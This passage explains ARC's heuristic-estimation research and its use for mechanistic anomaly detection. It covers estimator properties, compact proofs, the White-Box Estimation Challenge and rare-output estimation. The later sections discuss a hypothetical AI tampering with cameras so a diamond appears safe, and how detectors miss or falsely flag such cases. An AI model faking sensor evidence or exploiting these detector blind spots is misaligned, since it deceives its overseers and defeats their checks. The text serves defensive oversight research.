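Causal scrubbing can also serve as a heuristic estimator. Since it runs the tree of separate paths, the natural default is to draw a separate random input for each path. This assumes the paths are independent of each other and of the network's actual input. An argument then groups the paths. Paths in the same group share one random input, except in one group, which keeps the actual input.

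As a reminder, the toy network's tree is

x₁ + A1(x₂) + A2(x₃) + B(x₄ + A1(x₅) + A2(x₆))

Six separate random inputs give an average output of 11.25, the same estimate as treating x and a1 as independent. If x₄ and x₅ share an input, the estimate is exactly 11.5. Grouping these two paths accounts for the dependence between x and a1, as tracking their covariance does, but without the Gaussian approximation. No path needs to keep the actual input, because we are estimating only the average output. To estimate a loss, some path would have to keep it, because the loss compares each output with the right answer for that input.

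Information gain provides a price for a grouping. If the dataset has D inputs, the tree has T paths and there are g groups apart from the special one, the number of possible combinations of inputs falls from D^T to D^g. The price is

(T − g) log₂ D

In the toy network, grouping x₄ with x₅ leaves five groups and takes (6 − 5) · log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Keeping the actual input on all six paths takes 6 bits and just runs the original network. Claims about what a part means can add bits too, since they also reduce the number of allowed combinations. With a dataset of 1,000 inputs, the same grouping would take about 10 bits, which is awkward because the explanation is no more complicated.

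This estimator works unchanged on a single new input, which matters for anomaly detection. The special group receives the new input and the other groups receive random ones. But the estimator takes a lot of compute, because deep networks have many paths and each estimate needs many random draws.

### What a good estimator should satisfy

Christiano and colleagues proposed six properties in 2022:

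- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
- A proof that a quantity is at least zero can serve as an argument that keeps its estimate at zero or above, whatever other arguments are present.
- Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
- Repeating or reordering arguments makes no difference.
- If no argument relates X to Y, the estimate of XY is the product of their separate estimates.

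They knew of no estimator with all six. Cumulant propagation has all of them except respect for proofs, because it can estimate that the average of a square is negative. They did not require every argument to improve the estimate, because a valid argument can make it worse, as with the cherry-picked attention heads. In his 2024 doctoral thesis, Eric Neyman described an algorithm for Boolean circuits that respects proofs and handles sums correctly, but uninformative arguments can change its estimates.

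Christiano and colleagues added another requirement in 2024, which is that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it could, it should already have corrected them. They expressed this idea as two formal properties. Iterated estimation says that, if Π′ is a subset of the arguments in Π,

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

In the square root example, the estimate with no arguments is 90. A proof about √101 will change it to 90.5, but without that proof, the best guess of the future estimate is still 90.

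Error orthogonality says that the error in an estimate should not be predictable from the estimate of any other quantity X. If Π₁ and Π₂ are subsets of Π,

G((Y − G(Y | Π)) · G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0

If this were not zero, adding some multiple of the estimate of X to the estimate of Y would improve it.

Both properties are hard to use in a search for an estimator. They apply only when an estimator estimates its own output, so they barely constrain its estimates of simple quantities. An estimator might also satisfy iterated estimation by recognising any expression of the form G(Y | Π) and returning G(Y | Π′), without having any general ability to anticipate new arguments.

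The 2024 paper therefore tried replacing the two original properties with one called accuracy, which requires an estimator's errors to be uncorrelated with some simpler predictor over a chosen distribution of problems. Its theorems are about accuracy and do not show whether any good estimator can satisfy the original two.

The main test case was the average product of n jointly Gaussian variables with mean zero. For four variables, this is

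σ₁₂σ₃₄ + σ₁₃σ₂₄ + σ₁₄σ₂₃

with one term for each way of dividing the variables into pairs. For 20 variables there are more than 650 million terms. An argument can add up a large, well-organised subset of them quickly. The difficulty is combining two such arguments, because the right weights depend on how many terms they have in common. Christiano and colleagues proved that computing this overlap exactly is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a large logic puzzle. They also found a sampling method that combines arguments approximately, but it can take exponentially long when two arguments are nearly identical. They concluded that accuracy was not an adequate substitute and had no other property to propose that satisfied them.

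### The missing general estimator

The most serious objection to this programme is that nobody has a general estimator, and there is little evidence that one exists. Critics also question whether independence is the right foundation for explaining networks. For example, nobody has proposed an independence assumption that describes how an image model generates the irregular texture of a cat's fur. Surprise accounting can compare existing explanations, but it does not provide the assumptions they need.

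ARC accepts part of this criticism. Its researchers say they used to focus too much on one formal approach, and they are now less committed to any particular kind of estimator. They still want explanations to be mathematical objects. Christiano and colleagues argue that this would allow explanations of behaviours that no person could understand, without requiring the certainty of a proof.

ARC's 2024 paper suggests modelling the network's activations directly. A simple version fits a Gaussian to each layer in turn, much as covariance propagation does. A better version would need a richer family of distributions and a training objective that rewards consistency between layers and a good explanation of the behaviour. Modelling one layer at a time can lose essential information. Suppose one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function h(x) and passes on both x and the result. The next layer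 computes h(x) again and checks whether the two results match, which they always do. But if the model of the first layer treats h(x) as a random bit independent of x, it predicts a match only half the time. To avoid this, ARC suggests modelling all the layers together.

The programme remains speculative, and ARC's executive director calls it "an ambitious bet" in *Returning to ARC*. But its immediate goal has become easier to check. According to *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, ARC now wants estimates of a network's outputs that are certifiably at least as accurate as sampling. An estimator could meet this goal for one class of networks without working for every mathematical quantity. ARC says this work has produced many concrete technical problems, and that its older overviews leave out much of what it now considers central.

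## How errors in the decomposition spread into estimates

An estimator that passes statistics through a graph makes a small approximation at each step. Many of the errors would cancel if they were unrelated, but networks often use the same information in several places, so the estimator can make the same mistake in each place.

### Treating one unknown as several

The simplest case is the network described earlier, from ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, in which one layer repeats another's work. The first layer maps x to the pair (x, h(x)), where h is a complicated function that returns 1 on half of all inputs and 0 on the rest. The second layer computes h(x) again and returns 1 if the result equals the second entry of the pair, so the output is always 1.

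Treating h(x) as a coin flip is reasonable, since it is 1 on half of all inputs. The estimate goes wrong when the next layer computes h(x) again and the estimator treats the result as a second, independent flip. As ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* points out, an estimator that detected the repetition could use a single coin and get the right answer without working out h. The error grows quickly with the number of checks. If a network ran ten such checks on ten different functions and required all of them to pass, the estimate would be 1/1,024 and the correct value would still be 1.

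ARC's suggested fix, modelling all the layers together, can also produce wrong estimates. If the model of the activations allows combinations that no input could produce, the network's checks will seem to fail sometimes when they never do. If it allows only possible combinations, it amounts to a distribution over real inputs, so it can give a rare event some probability only by including an input that causes it. Suppose a function is equally likely to return 0 on all N inputs or to return 1 on exactly one of them, and it is computationally hard to tell which. A sensible estimate of how often the function returns 1 is 1/(2N), but this kind of estimator would usually have to give 0. ARC suspects that estimates will have to come from summary statistics, such as averages and covariances, that may not belong to any real distribution.

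Shared causes matter most for rare events. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a hypothetical detector that flags an output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. An analyst who knows they are independent needs only about three million runs to estimate the three probabilities separately, instead of the 10¹⁸ or so needed to see a catastrophe.

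If the three conditions have the same cause and always occur together, the chance of all three is 10⁻⁶, a trillion times the estimate that assumes independence. A few million runs would probably reveal a link that strong, because whenever one condition held, the others would too. If a shared cause accounts for only one in a thousand of each condition's occurrences, the chance of all three is about 10⁻⁹, still a billion times the independent estimate. A few million runs would almost certainly not reveal this weaker link, so the analyst would have to find the cause in the network's structure.

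### Compact proofs

A proof avoids this danger by allowing for every way the parts could be related. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured the drawbacks of this approach. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average.

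Each proof combines a calculation on the model's weights with an argument that the result cannot exceed the model's true accuracy. The length of a proof is roughly the amount of work in its calculation. The longest proof runs the model on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible sequences, which gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the model.

An explanation shortens the proof by reducing the number of cases to check. In these models, the attention head attends much more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Gross and colleagues proved that such a model gets a sequence right if it gets a set of simpler sequences right, each with at most three distinct numbers from the original: the largest, the last and one other. Checking only the simpler sequences cuts the work by a factor of about four million. An even shorter proof groups together all the numbers well below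 the largest and assumes the worst case for them.

The proof assumes that each unexplained part takes whatever value would harm the model's performance most. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation. Resample ablation instead uses the part's value from another input. The table shows the average guarantee over the 151 models.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
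| Check sequences with up to three distinct numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also assume the worst about small numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Same, but treating linked terms separately | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Also simplify the direct path from input to output | 2²¹ | 63.3% |
| Same, with a cruder bound on what the simplification leaves out | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

The fourth row involves the same mistake as the h(x) example. Suppose a margin is the sum of two terms, y and z − y, where y can be anything from 0 to 10 and z is 0 or 1. The sum is z, so it is never below 0. But a proof that minimises the terms separately takes y = 0 in the first and y = 10 in the second, and gets a lower bound of −10. Gross and colleagues avoided most of this error by moving the part of the second term that depends on y into the first term before minimising. This doubled the guarantee with about the same amount of computation.

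The last row shows that a crude bound on the leftover part of the direct path makes the guarantee worthless, even though the direct path contributes almost nothing to these models' answers.

Noise becomes a bigger problem when it passes through several steps. The model's attention scores come from a product of four matrices. One simple component, with a size of about 7,800, accounts for nearly all of that product, and the next largest has a size of about 13. Simplifying the finished product therefore introduces little error. But if a proof simplifies each matrix separately, to avoid multiplying them out, its error bound must cover the worst way the small errors could combine. That bound is orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guarantees nothing.

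Suppose a calculation multiplies 32 numbers, each of which could be 10% too high or too low. If every number is 10% too high, the product is about 21 times the true value (1.1³²). If the errors are independent, the product will usually be within a factor of two of the true value.

Better explanations led to better guarantees. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was stronger for models whose attention scores were closer to a single component. But Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short explanation exists for why noise doesn't build up across layers, and they suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with heuristic ones. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) discusses deriving such proofs from a sparse crosscoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but shares its features across layers. One procedure could then produce a proof for any model that has a crosscoder.

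### The matching sampling principle

Heuristic estimates come with no guarantee, so they need a different standard. In 2025 ARC chose random sampling as the benchmark. Running the network on N random inputs and averaging the outputs gives an expected squared error equal to the output's variance divided by N. ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that an estimator can always do as well as sampling by reasoning from the network's structure, if it has the right explanation.

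More exactly, let M be a network architecture with weights θ that takes two inputs, a context c and a random input x. ARC conjectures that each architecture has an estimator G, and each choice of weights has an explanation π that is at most a constant factor longer than the weights themselves. For any tolerance ε, the estimator should meet three requirements:

- It takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the network 1/ε² times.
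- Its squared error, averaged over random contexts, is no worse than sampling's:

  E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x M(c, x)]

- It is mechanistic.

The context prevents the explanation from just containing the answer, as an estimator could in surprise accounting. If there were only one average to estimate, the explanation could include it. But the explanation is too short to list the answers for every possible context, so it has to describe something more general about the network.

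ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but it gives an example. Suppose a network takes n-bit inputs, and the only available argument suggests an average output of 0. The estimator then runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampler would estimate the average as about 1. A mechanistic estimator would give 100/2ⁿ, because there is no structural reason to expect the other inputs to behave like those 100. ARC believes that if the network does always return 1, there is a short explanation of why, and the estimator should need that explanation before giving 1 as its estimate.

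ARC aims only to match sampling because some facts about a network may have no explanation. For example, a circuit might depend on ten of its input bits and happen to return 1 for 49% of their 1,024 settings. An explanation can identify the ten bits, but the estimator must still check the settings one by one. ARC expects that an estimator that always does at least as well as sampling will do much better on networks with a lot of structure, as in the example with three conditions.

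### Wide random networks

The first large test used networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of a given network on Gaussian inputs. Their method, cumulant propagation, tracks cumulants up to a chosen order K.

They proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough error, their method is faster than sampling by a factor of n, the number of neurons in a layer. Reaching a mean squared error of ε² takes time proportional to n²/ε² by sampling and n/ε² by their method. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but their experiments mostly used ReLUs.

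The error analysis also showed that the obvious version of the algorithm fails. To pass a covariance through a non-linear function, the algorithm sums the first few terms of a series in powers of that covariance. The covariance between two different neurons is typically about 1/√n, so the omitted terms are tiny in a wide network. But a neuron's covariance with itself does not shrink as the network widens, and neither do the terms omitted from its series. Wu and colleagues handle these covariances separately. Without this and a related correction, the error stopped falling as they widened the network.

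With both corrections, the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ. Its dependence on the number of layers L is harder to analyse, but Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, a bound that grows with depth and shrinks with width. With 256 neurons per layer, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 for four. With eight layers, they began to do worse than sampling when K reached 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The method does less well on running time, because its code spends most of its time on steps that account for few of the operations.

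The method is especially good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether its input exceeded 3, and compared the method with about 5,700 random samples, which took a similar number of operations. Sampling does worse than guessing zero once the true probability falls below one in 5,700. The method had a relative error under 30% for probabilities 100 times lower than that, and it beat every alternative they tried down to probabilities nearly 10,000 times lower.

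### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invited others to improve on these methods because they break down as networks get deeper. ARC ran the 2026 contest with the competition platform AIcrowd. Entrants received the weights of random ReLU networks and had to estimate the networks' average outputs by any method within a compute limit. The results below are participants' own measurements from their public write-ups.

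The Phase 1 networks had 32 layers of 256 neurons each. *A technique census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) reviewed the published entries and found that sampling, improved by various tricks, beat propagation. One participant found that the mean squared error of covariance propagation was about 40 times that of plain sampling. The leaders published nothing, so nobody outside their teams knows which approach did best.

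Nearly all of covariance propagation's error came from the means. With the true means and the propagated variances, the mean squared error was 1.4 × 10⁻⁶. With the propagated means and the true variances, it was 7.1 × 10⁻⁵. The participant hyojun_kwon traced this to errors in a layer's mean, which pass to the next layer at almost full size. If each layer halved the errors it received and added an error of 1, the total would never exceed 2. Without the halving, the total could reach 32 after 32 layers.

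In practice the errors partly cancel, because those from different layers tend to have opposite signs. This makes them difficult to fix, since correcting the estimate partway through the network could reduce this cancellation and make the final estimate worse. Similarly, adding a true statement about one attention head can worsen an estimate when another head offsets the first.

Correcting the final means worked better. pscamillo (2026), in *Characterizing a systematic scale bias in Gaussian-closure activation estimation*, found that covariance propagation consistently overestimated them, and that multiplying them all by 0.992 cut the mean squared error about threefold. At this depth, this did as well as tracking third-order cumulants, which took 500 times as much compute. According to kwon's measurements, the gain from the organisers' third-order method fell from 46-fold at depth 4 to 1.3-fold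 at depth 32, where the method also became unstable. jamesrahenry, who reports these gains, does not give their baseline.

About 97.5% of the error from the Gaussian approximation came from about 66 neurons whose inputs were close to the ReLU's threshold, so they were active on some of the network's inputs and inactive on others. Another team found that such neurons tend to cross the threshold together, and that this tendency is stronger in deeper layers. An estimator that treats each neuron separately doesn't account for this correlation.

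Propagation was still useful when combined with sampling. Kwon used it to estimate average activations partway through the network, then used the difference between these averages and the sampled ones to correct the sampled output. This reduced the variance 2.4-fold on new networks.

Phase 2 used networks with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons each, and propagation did much better than sampling. *Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, describes an entry that ranked about tenth in September 2026, while the phase was still running. The entry tracked third-order cumulants and part of the fourth-order ones. The contest's score is the mean squared error multiplied by the share of the budget used, and the entry's score was about 200 times better than sampling's.

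This reversal is consistent with Wu and colleagues' conjecture that the ratio of depth to width determines the error. The rows below use different versions of propagation and different measures of performance, so only the general pattern is informative.

| Neurons per layer | Layers | Depth ÷ width | Propagation compared with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2 | 1/128 | About 1,000 times better |
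| 256 | 4 | 1/64 | 10 to 100 times better |
| 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 | About 200 times better |
| 256 | 8 | 1/32 | Worse at fourth order |
| 256 | 32 | 1/8 | Worse |

504aldo also measured how an error in one statistic affects the final estimate. A full list of third-order cumulants has an entry for every trio of neurons, but the next ReLU uses only those in which a neuron appears at least twice. Most of these, written κ(Xᵢ, Xᵢ, Xⱼ), describe how one neuron's variability depends on another's value. If ε is the relative error in these, the final mean squared error rises by about

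4.2 × 10⁻⁶ · ε²

The entry's total error was about 2.1 × 10⁻⁸, so a 2% error in the statistic adds less than a tenth to the total, while a 10% error triples it. A quadratic law makes sense if the error in the output is proportional to the error in the statistic, because the squared output error is then proportional to the square of the statistic's error. But 504aldo fitted the law to only two points, which is too few to confirm its shape.

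The cumulants that the ReLU does not use still matter, because later layers mix them into the ones it does. Keeping only the cumulants with a repeated neuron made the error 45 times larger. Other shortcuts did little harm. 504aldo could replace most of the fourth-order information the entry needed with a multiple of the covariance, using one multiplier per layer, which halved the error compared with leaving the information out. Using the same shortcut for the cumulants that involve only a single neuron made the error 15 times larger. More precise arithmetic made no difference, so nearly all the remaining error came from cumulants the method did not track.

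### Rare outputs of small language models

Random networks are an easy case for these methods, because the higher cumulants are usually small in a wide random network. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied trained transformers with one, two and four layers. They generated random inputs in eight ways, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or unconnected English words, and estimated how often a given token would be the model's top prediction. They chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they had measured by running the model on about four billion samples. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

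Importance sampling methods look for inputs that make the target token likely, then give each input less weight to account for how rarely it would occur by chance. They can work only if they find such inputs. Quadratic Logit Decomposition uses the presumption of independence instead. It splits the model's final activation into two uncorrelated parts, a and b, and combines every observed a with every observed b. This turns 65,536 real activations into about four billion artificial ones. The estimate is the fraction of these that would produce the token.

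Uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other. Suppose (a, b) is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and the model outputs the token when a + b is 2. Here a and b are uncorrelated, and their sum is never 2, so the true probability of the token is 0. But a and b each equal 1 a quarter of the time, so treating them as independent gives an estimate of 1/16.

Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling generally did better than methods that extrapolate from activations, and that both beat ordinary sampling. However, they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, partly because their measure of error is undefined for an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that nobody would have those probabilities in real use, and they introduce a measure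 that can score zeros directly. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, and Quadratic Logit Decomposition tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest ones.

They also proposed a method that reaches a rare event in stages. For example, it can estimate a one-in-a-million probability as the product of six one-in-ten probabilities. At each stage, it keeps the activations closest to producing the token and makes varied copies of them. This method was less biased than Quadratic Logit Decomposition, but its errors varied more from token to token. It also makes its own independence assumption, because its model of which activations are plausible treats their coordinates as independent after rescaling. Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates to this model.

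Which method is better depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Wu and Hilton's measure of error, for a true probability p and an estimate q, is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, and one ten times too high scores 1.4, where lower is better. Quadratic Logit Decomposition does better on this measure because it tends to overestimate, while the newer method does better when both kinds of error are penalized about equally. For an audit of catastrophic risks, overestimates are probably safer, but a method that always overestimates may be unable to distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one.

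Learned features could make rare events even harder to estimate. ARC notes that a sparse autoencoder's training data will probably contain no catastrophic inputs, so the autoencoder may not learn the features that matter for them. For example, a feature for lethality might be essential for predicting a catastrophe but nearly useless for reconstructing ordinary activations. In an attribution graph, the information missing from the learned features would end up in the error nodes.

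### Recording structure during training

ARC expects to need more than the final weights to estimate what a trained network will do. Training can make particular high-order cumulants large, and a method that drops everything above third or fourth order would miss them. Wu and colleagues had a related problem when they trained a small network to imitate another by minimising their own estimate of the loss. The method worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because their estimates have good guarantees only for random weights.

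ARC therefore has a second version of the matching sampling principle, called "train and explain". For every training algorithm T, there should be an explaining algorithm E that takes about as long to run. E receives the same random choices as T and builds up the explanation as T builds up structure in the weights. The estimator then has to match sampling on average over training runs. If E takes exactly as long as T, running both doubles the computation needed for training, which ARC considers a small sacrifice to avoid a catastrophe.

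Observing training could also reveal facts that are hard to recover later. Suppose a training algorithm tries many random networks and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by chance. The weights may contain no structure that explains the high average, but E could record the selection as it happened. The estimator would have to rely on this record without a quick way to check it. ARC accepts this because the principle requires the estimates to be accurate whether or not anyone can verify the explanation.

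So far, ARC has worked on a narrow case of this problem, a network with one very wide hidden layer in which training changes only the second layer of weights. The explanation is a set of tables of coefficients that describe the network as a polynomial in its inputs. ARC believes an algorithm could learn these tables during training. The network's average output then depends on an infinite sum over combinations of the tables. In 2025, ARC could approximate this sum by brute force if the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input, but it had no efficient method for layers that were large but not enormous.

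Even tiny trained networks can be hard to explain. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of models with fewer than 1,500 weights, trained on tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. ARC treats an estimate of a model's accuracy derived from its structure as an explanation of why the model performs well. It still calls these models "uninterpreted" in the collection's subtitle.

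## Turning a decomposition into an anomaly detector

An anomaly detector needs more than an estimate of a network's average behaviour, because it has to judge individual inputs whose outputs look fine. In *Heuristic Arguments*, a talk about ARC's work, Neyman describes a model that does exactly what its developers want on a trusted set D. The model then gets a high reward on a new input x*, and the developers want to know whether it did so for the same reasons as on D.

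ARC's proposal, mechanistic anomaly detection, uses a heuristic estimator G. Let L(x) be the network's loss on input x, which is low when the output looks good. In the diamond example, it is low when the predicted pictures show the diamond. The procedure has four steps:

1. Check that the average loss on the trusted set, E_D[L(x)], is low.
2. Search for arguments π, as cheap as possible, that make the estimate G(E_D[L(x)] | π) low too.
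3. Keep π fixed and compute G(L(x*) | π) for the new input.
4. Flag x* if this estimate is high although the actual loss L(x*) is low.

If the actual loss is high, the output looks bad, so people can notice the problem without a detector. If the estimated and actual losses are both low, the arguments that explain the trusted cases also explain the new one.

The detector works only because the estimator uses less information than the network. As Christiano and colleagues explain, an estimator should use the arguments it is given, not generate new ones. An estimator that searched for new arguments on x* might find that a fake picture keeps the image steady, and would then return a low loss. The arguments also have to be short, because a π that described the whole network would explain every output, including the anomalous ones.

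Ordinary outlier detection, which looks for unusual activations, is simpler than using a decomposition, but Neyman gives two reasons why it may not be enough. First, it treats all directions in activation space as equally important, although some affect the model's behaviour much more than others. Second, an anomaly may depend on a combination of activations. Suppose three activations are each 1 or −1, and the four combinations whose product is 1 are equally common in the trusted set, while the others never occur. Each activation then averages zero and no two are correlated, so a Gaussian fitted to them gives (−1, −1, −1), whose product is −1, the same density as the trusted points. An explanation that used the product as a feature would reveal the anomaly.

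Another alternative is a probe, a small classifier that learns from a model's activations to tell two situations apart. But it needs labelled examples of both. *MAD Agenda*, an outside researcher's notes on the problem, points out that there is no particular reason to expect a probe trained without examples of the bad mechanism to respond correctly when that mechanism appears.

### Estimating the loss on one input

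Some estimators give only averages. Covariance propagation, for example, starts from the means and covariances of the inputs, and a single input has no covariance. One tentative way to adapt it is to write each value as its mean plus a deviation, A = μ_A + d_A and B = μ_B + d_B, so that

AB = μ_A μ_B + μ_A d_B + μ_B d_A + d_A d_B

The average of the last term is the covariance of A and B. The estimator can therefore keep this term if the arguments include the pair and drop it otherwise. If A and B both have mean 0 and both equal 2 on the new input, the estimated product is 4 with the pair and 0 without it.

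An ablated circuit needs no such adaptation, since random trusted inputs can supply the activations outside it, as in causal scrubbing. However, this only works if the behaviour varies across the trusted set. If a model's logit difference is 3 on every trusted input, replacing all its activations with those from another trusted input still gives 3. An empty circuit would then explain the behaviour perfectly, but it would also return 3 for every new input and so never flag anything. ARC therefore defines the problem for a function whose value varies on the trusted set, and asks how much of the difference between its value on a new input and its average value comes from the normal reasons.

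A model of the activations offers a third way. The arguments determine a probability distribution over the network's internal values, and the detector flags an input whose values are too unlikely. Suppose two activations have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and the new input gives 1 and −1. If the arguments leave out the correlation, the squared distance from the mean is 1 + 1 = 2, which is exactly average for two independent Gaussian values. If they include it, the distance is

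(1 + 1 + 2 · 0.9) / (1 − 0.9²) = 20

which is extremely unusual. This measures how strange the activations are, not what the loss should be. If a researcher simply fits the distribution to recorded activations, the method is ordinary outlier detection. To be mechanistic, it has to track the correlations that explain why the network does well.

### Bad examples in the trusted set

A few cases of tampering may slip into the trusted set. Suppose the tampering mechanism takes 20 bits to describe and removes 10 bits of surprise from each trusted example it explains. A search for the lowest total surprise leaves the mechanism out if the trusted set contains one tampered example, but includes it if there are three, and the detector then stops flagging tampering.

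To fix this, ARC chooses a small number ε larger than the share of bad cases in the trusted set. Any part of the explanation that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the behaviour on that set counts as plausibly good. For a new input, the detector finds the plausibly good part that explains the least of the output, and raises an alarm if that part explains only a small amount.

For example, suppose ε is 1% and the diamond stays on camera because of locked doors in 70% of trusted cases, guards in 29.5% and tampering in 0.5%. A plausibly good explanation must include doors and guards but can omit tampering. If the diamond stays on camera because of tampering on a new input, some plausibly good explanation accounts for none of that behavior. The detector therefore flags the input without anyone having to identify which of the three reasons is bad.

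This depends on how the detector can divide up the explanation. It has to choose among mechanisms, like choosing terms from a sum. If it could accept or reject individual cases, it could make an exception for any input, and the test would be uninformative.

### How mistakes in the graph mislead the detector

In the following examples the model chooses between two answers, so a logit difference of s gives a loss of ln(1 + e⁻ˢ). The detector flags an input if the estimated loss is above 0.2 and the actual loss is below 0.2. Ablated heads contribute zero.

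The first mistake is to leave out both a negative head and the positive head it cancels. The table shows the three heads from the earlier example and a new one, H4, which contributes only on the new input.

| Head | Trusted inputs | New input |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | +3 | +3 |
| H2 | +2 | 0 |
| H3 | −2 | −2 |
| H4 | 0 | +2 |
| Total | 3 | 3 |

H1 alone is still the smallest explanation of the trusted inputs. It also gives 3 on the new input, for an estimated loss of 0.05, so the detector misses the change from H2 to H4. An explanation with H1, H2 and H3 gives 3 on the trusted inputs but only 1 on the new one, which raises the estimated loss to 0.31 and triggers an alarm.

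Keeping only the positive heads, H1 and H2, isn't enough, because together they contribute 5 on the trusted inputs and 3 on the new one, which still looks like a low loss. The detector would have to compare their total with the sum of all positive contributions. H1 and H2 supply all 5 on the trusted inputs, but only 3 of the 5 on the new input.

Parts that are too narrow cause false alarms. Suppose a model has separate features for a locked door, a guard and an alarm, and each adds 3 when active. On a new input, a steel shutter stops the robber, and a feature for shutters adds 3. The explanation doesn't include this feature, so the explanation gives 0. The estimated loss is 0.69, and the detector flags a harmless input. A single feature for "something blocks the robber" would have avoided this. But an even broader feature, "the picture stays the same", would also be active when someone tampers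 with the cameras, so the detector would miss the tampering.

Narrow features can cause alarms on familiar inputs. If an autoencoder splits one broad feature into 200, each responsible for 0.5% of the behaviour, and ε is 1%, a plausibly good explanation can omit any two of them. For every input, some such explanation omits the feature responsible for the output, so every input looks suspicious. ARC describes the same problem with a billion equally important mechanisms and an ε of one in a billion. It suggests making ε smaller, or having the AI choose plans whose reasons for success are distributed more like those in the trusted set.

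It isn't clear whether a detector should raise an alarm when a backup mechanism takes over. Suppose H1 normally adds 3, but on the new input it is inactive and a backup adds 3 instead. If the explanation includes only H1, its estimate is 0 and the detector raises an alarm. If it also includes the backup, the estimate is 3 and there is no alarm. When the backup is responsible for 0.2% of the trusted behaviour, the explanation can omit it if ε is 1% but not if ε is 0.1%. An alarm seems excessive if a misspelled name made H1 inactive but useful if an attacker disabled it, and the graph alone isn't enough to decide whether to raise one.

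Whether a detector catches an anomaly can depend on how it treats error nodes. Suppose that on trusted inputs a graph's features supply 2.5 of the logit difference and its error nodes supply 0.5, while on a new input the features supply 0.5 and the error nodes 2.5. If the detector copies the error nodes' values from the new input, as a local replacement model does, its estimate of the logit difference is still 3 and it misses the anomaly. If it keeps the error nodes at their trusted value of 0.5, the estimate is 1 and it flags the input.

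The second choice is safer but causes more false alarms, because an innocent request in an unfamiliar style could produce the same numbers. Better features would only partly help. According to *What is the functional role of SAE errors?*, recent improvements in learned features have not made the error term easier to understand, and some of it may be irreducible.

### A harmless defence that looks abnormal

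Even with a perfect graph, the detector might not be useful. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, illustrates one of his objections with an example in his 2025 series of posts, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. A robber sends a swarm of nanobots to take the diamond. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots them down, and the diamond falls back into place. If the trusted set contains no nanobots, the diamond is still on camera for a very unusual reason. Matolcsi doubts that anyone can draw a boundary that classifies this case as normal and tampering as anomalous.

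He also expects much less exotic events to cause alarms, such as a robber using a different type of drill. Others at ARC thought that a harmless event would have to be stranger than that to cause one. It is hard to say who is right without a working algorithm. One ARC researcher, replying to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, listed false alarms in anomaly detection among the objections that seem most serious.

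ARC had recognised the problem in its original proposal. If nobody tries to steal the diamond in the trusted set, a clever defence can look just as suspicious as tampering. ARC suggested using two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. If the diamond is safe, whether because nobody came or because a new defence worked, that one fact explains both readings. If a robber fakes both readings, the paths to the two sensors separate before they reach the diamond. The detector would look for explanations that account for each reading separately on the new input but for as little as possible of the agreement between them. ARC thought this might work for simple explanations such as cumulant propagation, but put it aside until it had a better theory of explanations.

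A later version relies on the inconsistent evidence that half-finished tampering leaves. Suppose an honest plan is to lock two doors, which must both be locked to keep the robber out, and a dishonest plan is to fake the pictures from two cameras. The detector deletes some of the actions and uses the model to predict what the cameras would show.

| Actions kept | Honest plan | Tampering |
|---|---|---|
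| Both | Diamond on both cameras | Diamond on both cameras |
| Only the first | Diamond on neither | Diamond on camera 1 only |
| Only the second | Diamond on neither | Diamond on camera 2 only |
| Neither | Diamond on neither | Diamond on neither |

This handles the nanobot example better than a measure of novelty does, because an unfamiliar defence can fail without making the cameras disagree. Matolcsi likes the idea but lists several problems. A plan with 20 actions has about a million subsets, although an efficient search might avoid checking them all. The AI could also hire someone to fake both pictures, which is a single action that either happens or doesn't. If the robber is the one tampering with the cameras, an honest AI that defends only half of them leaves the others showing something different, so the detector would flag its plan. ARC acknowledges this last weakness and has no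 solution.

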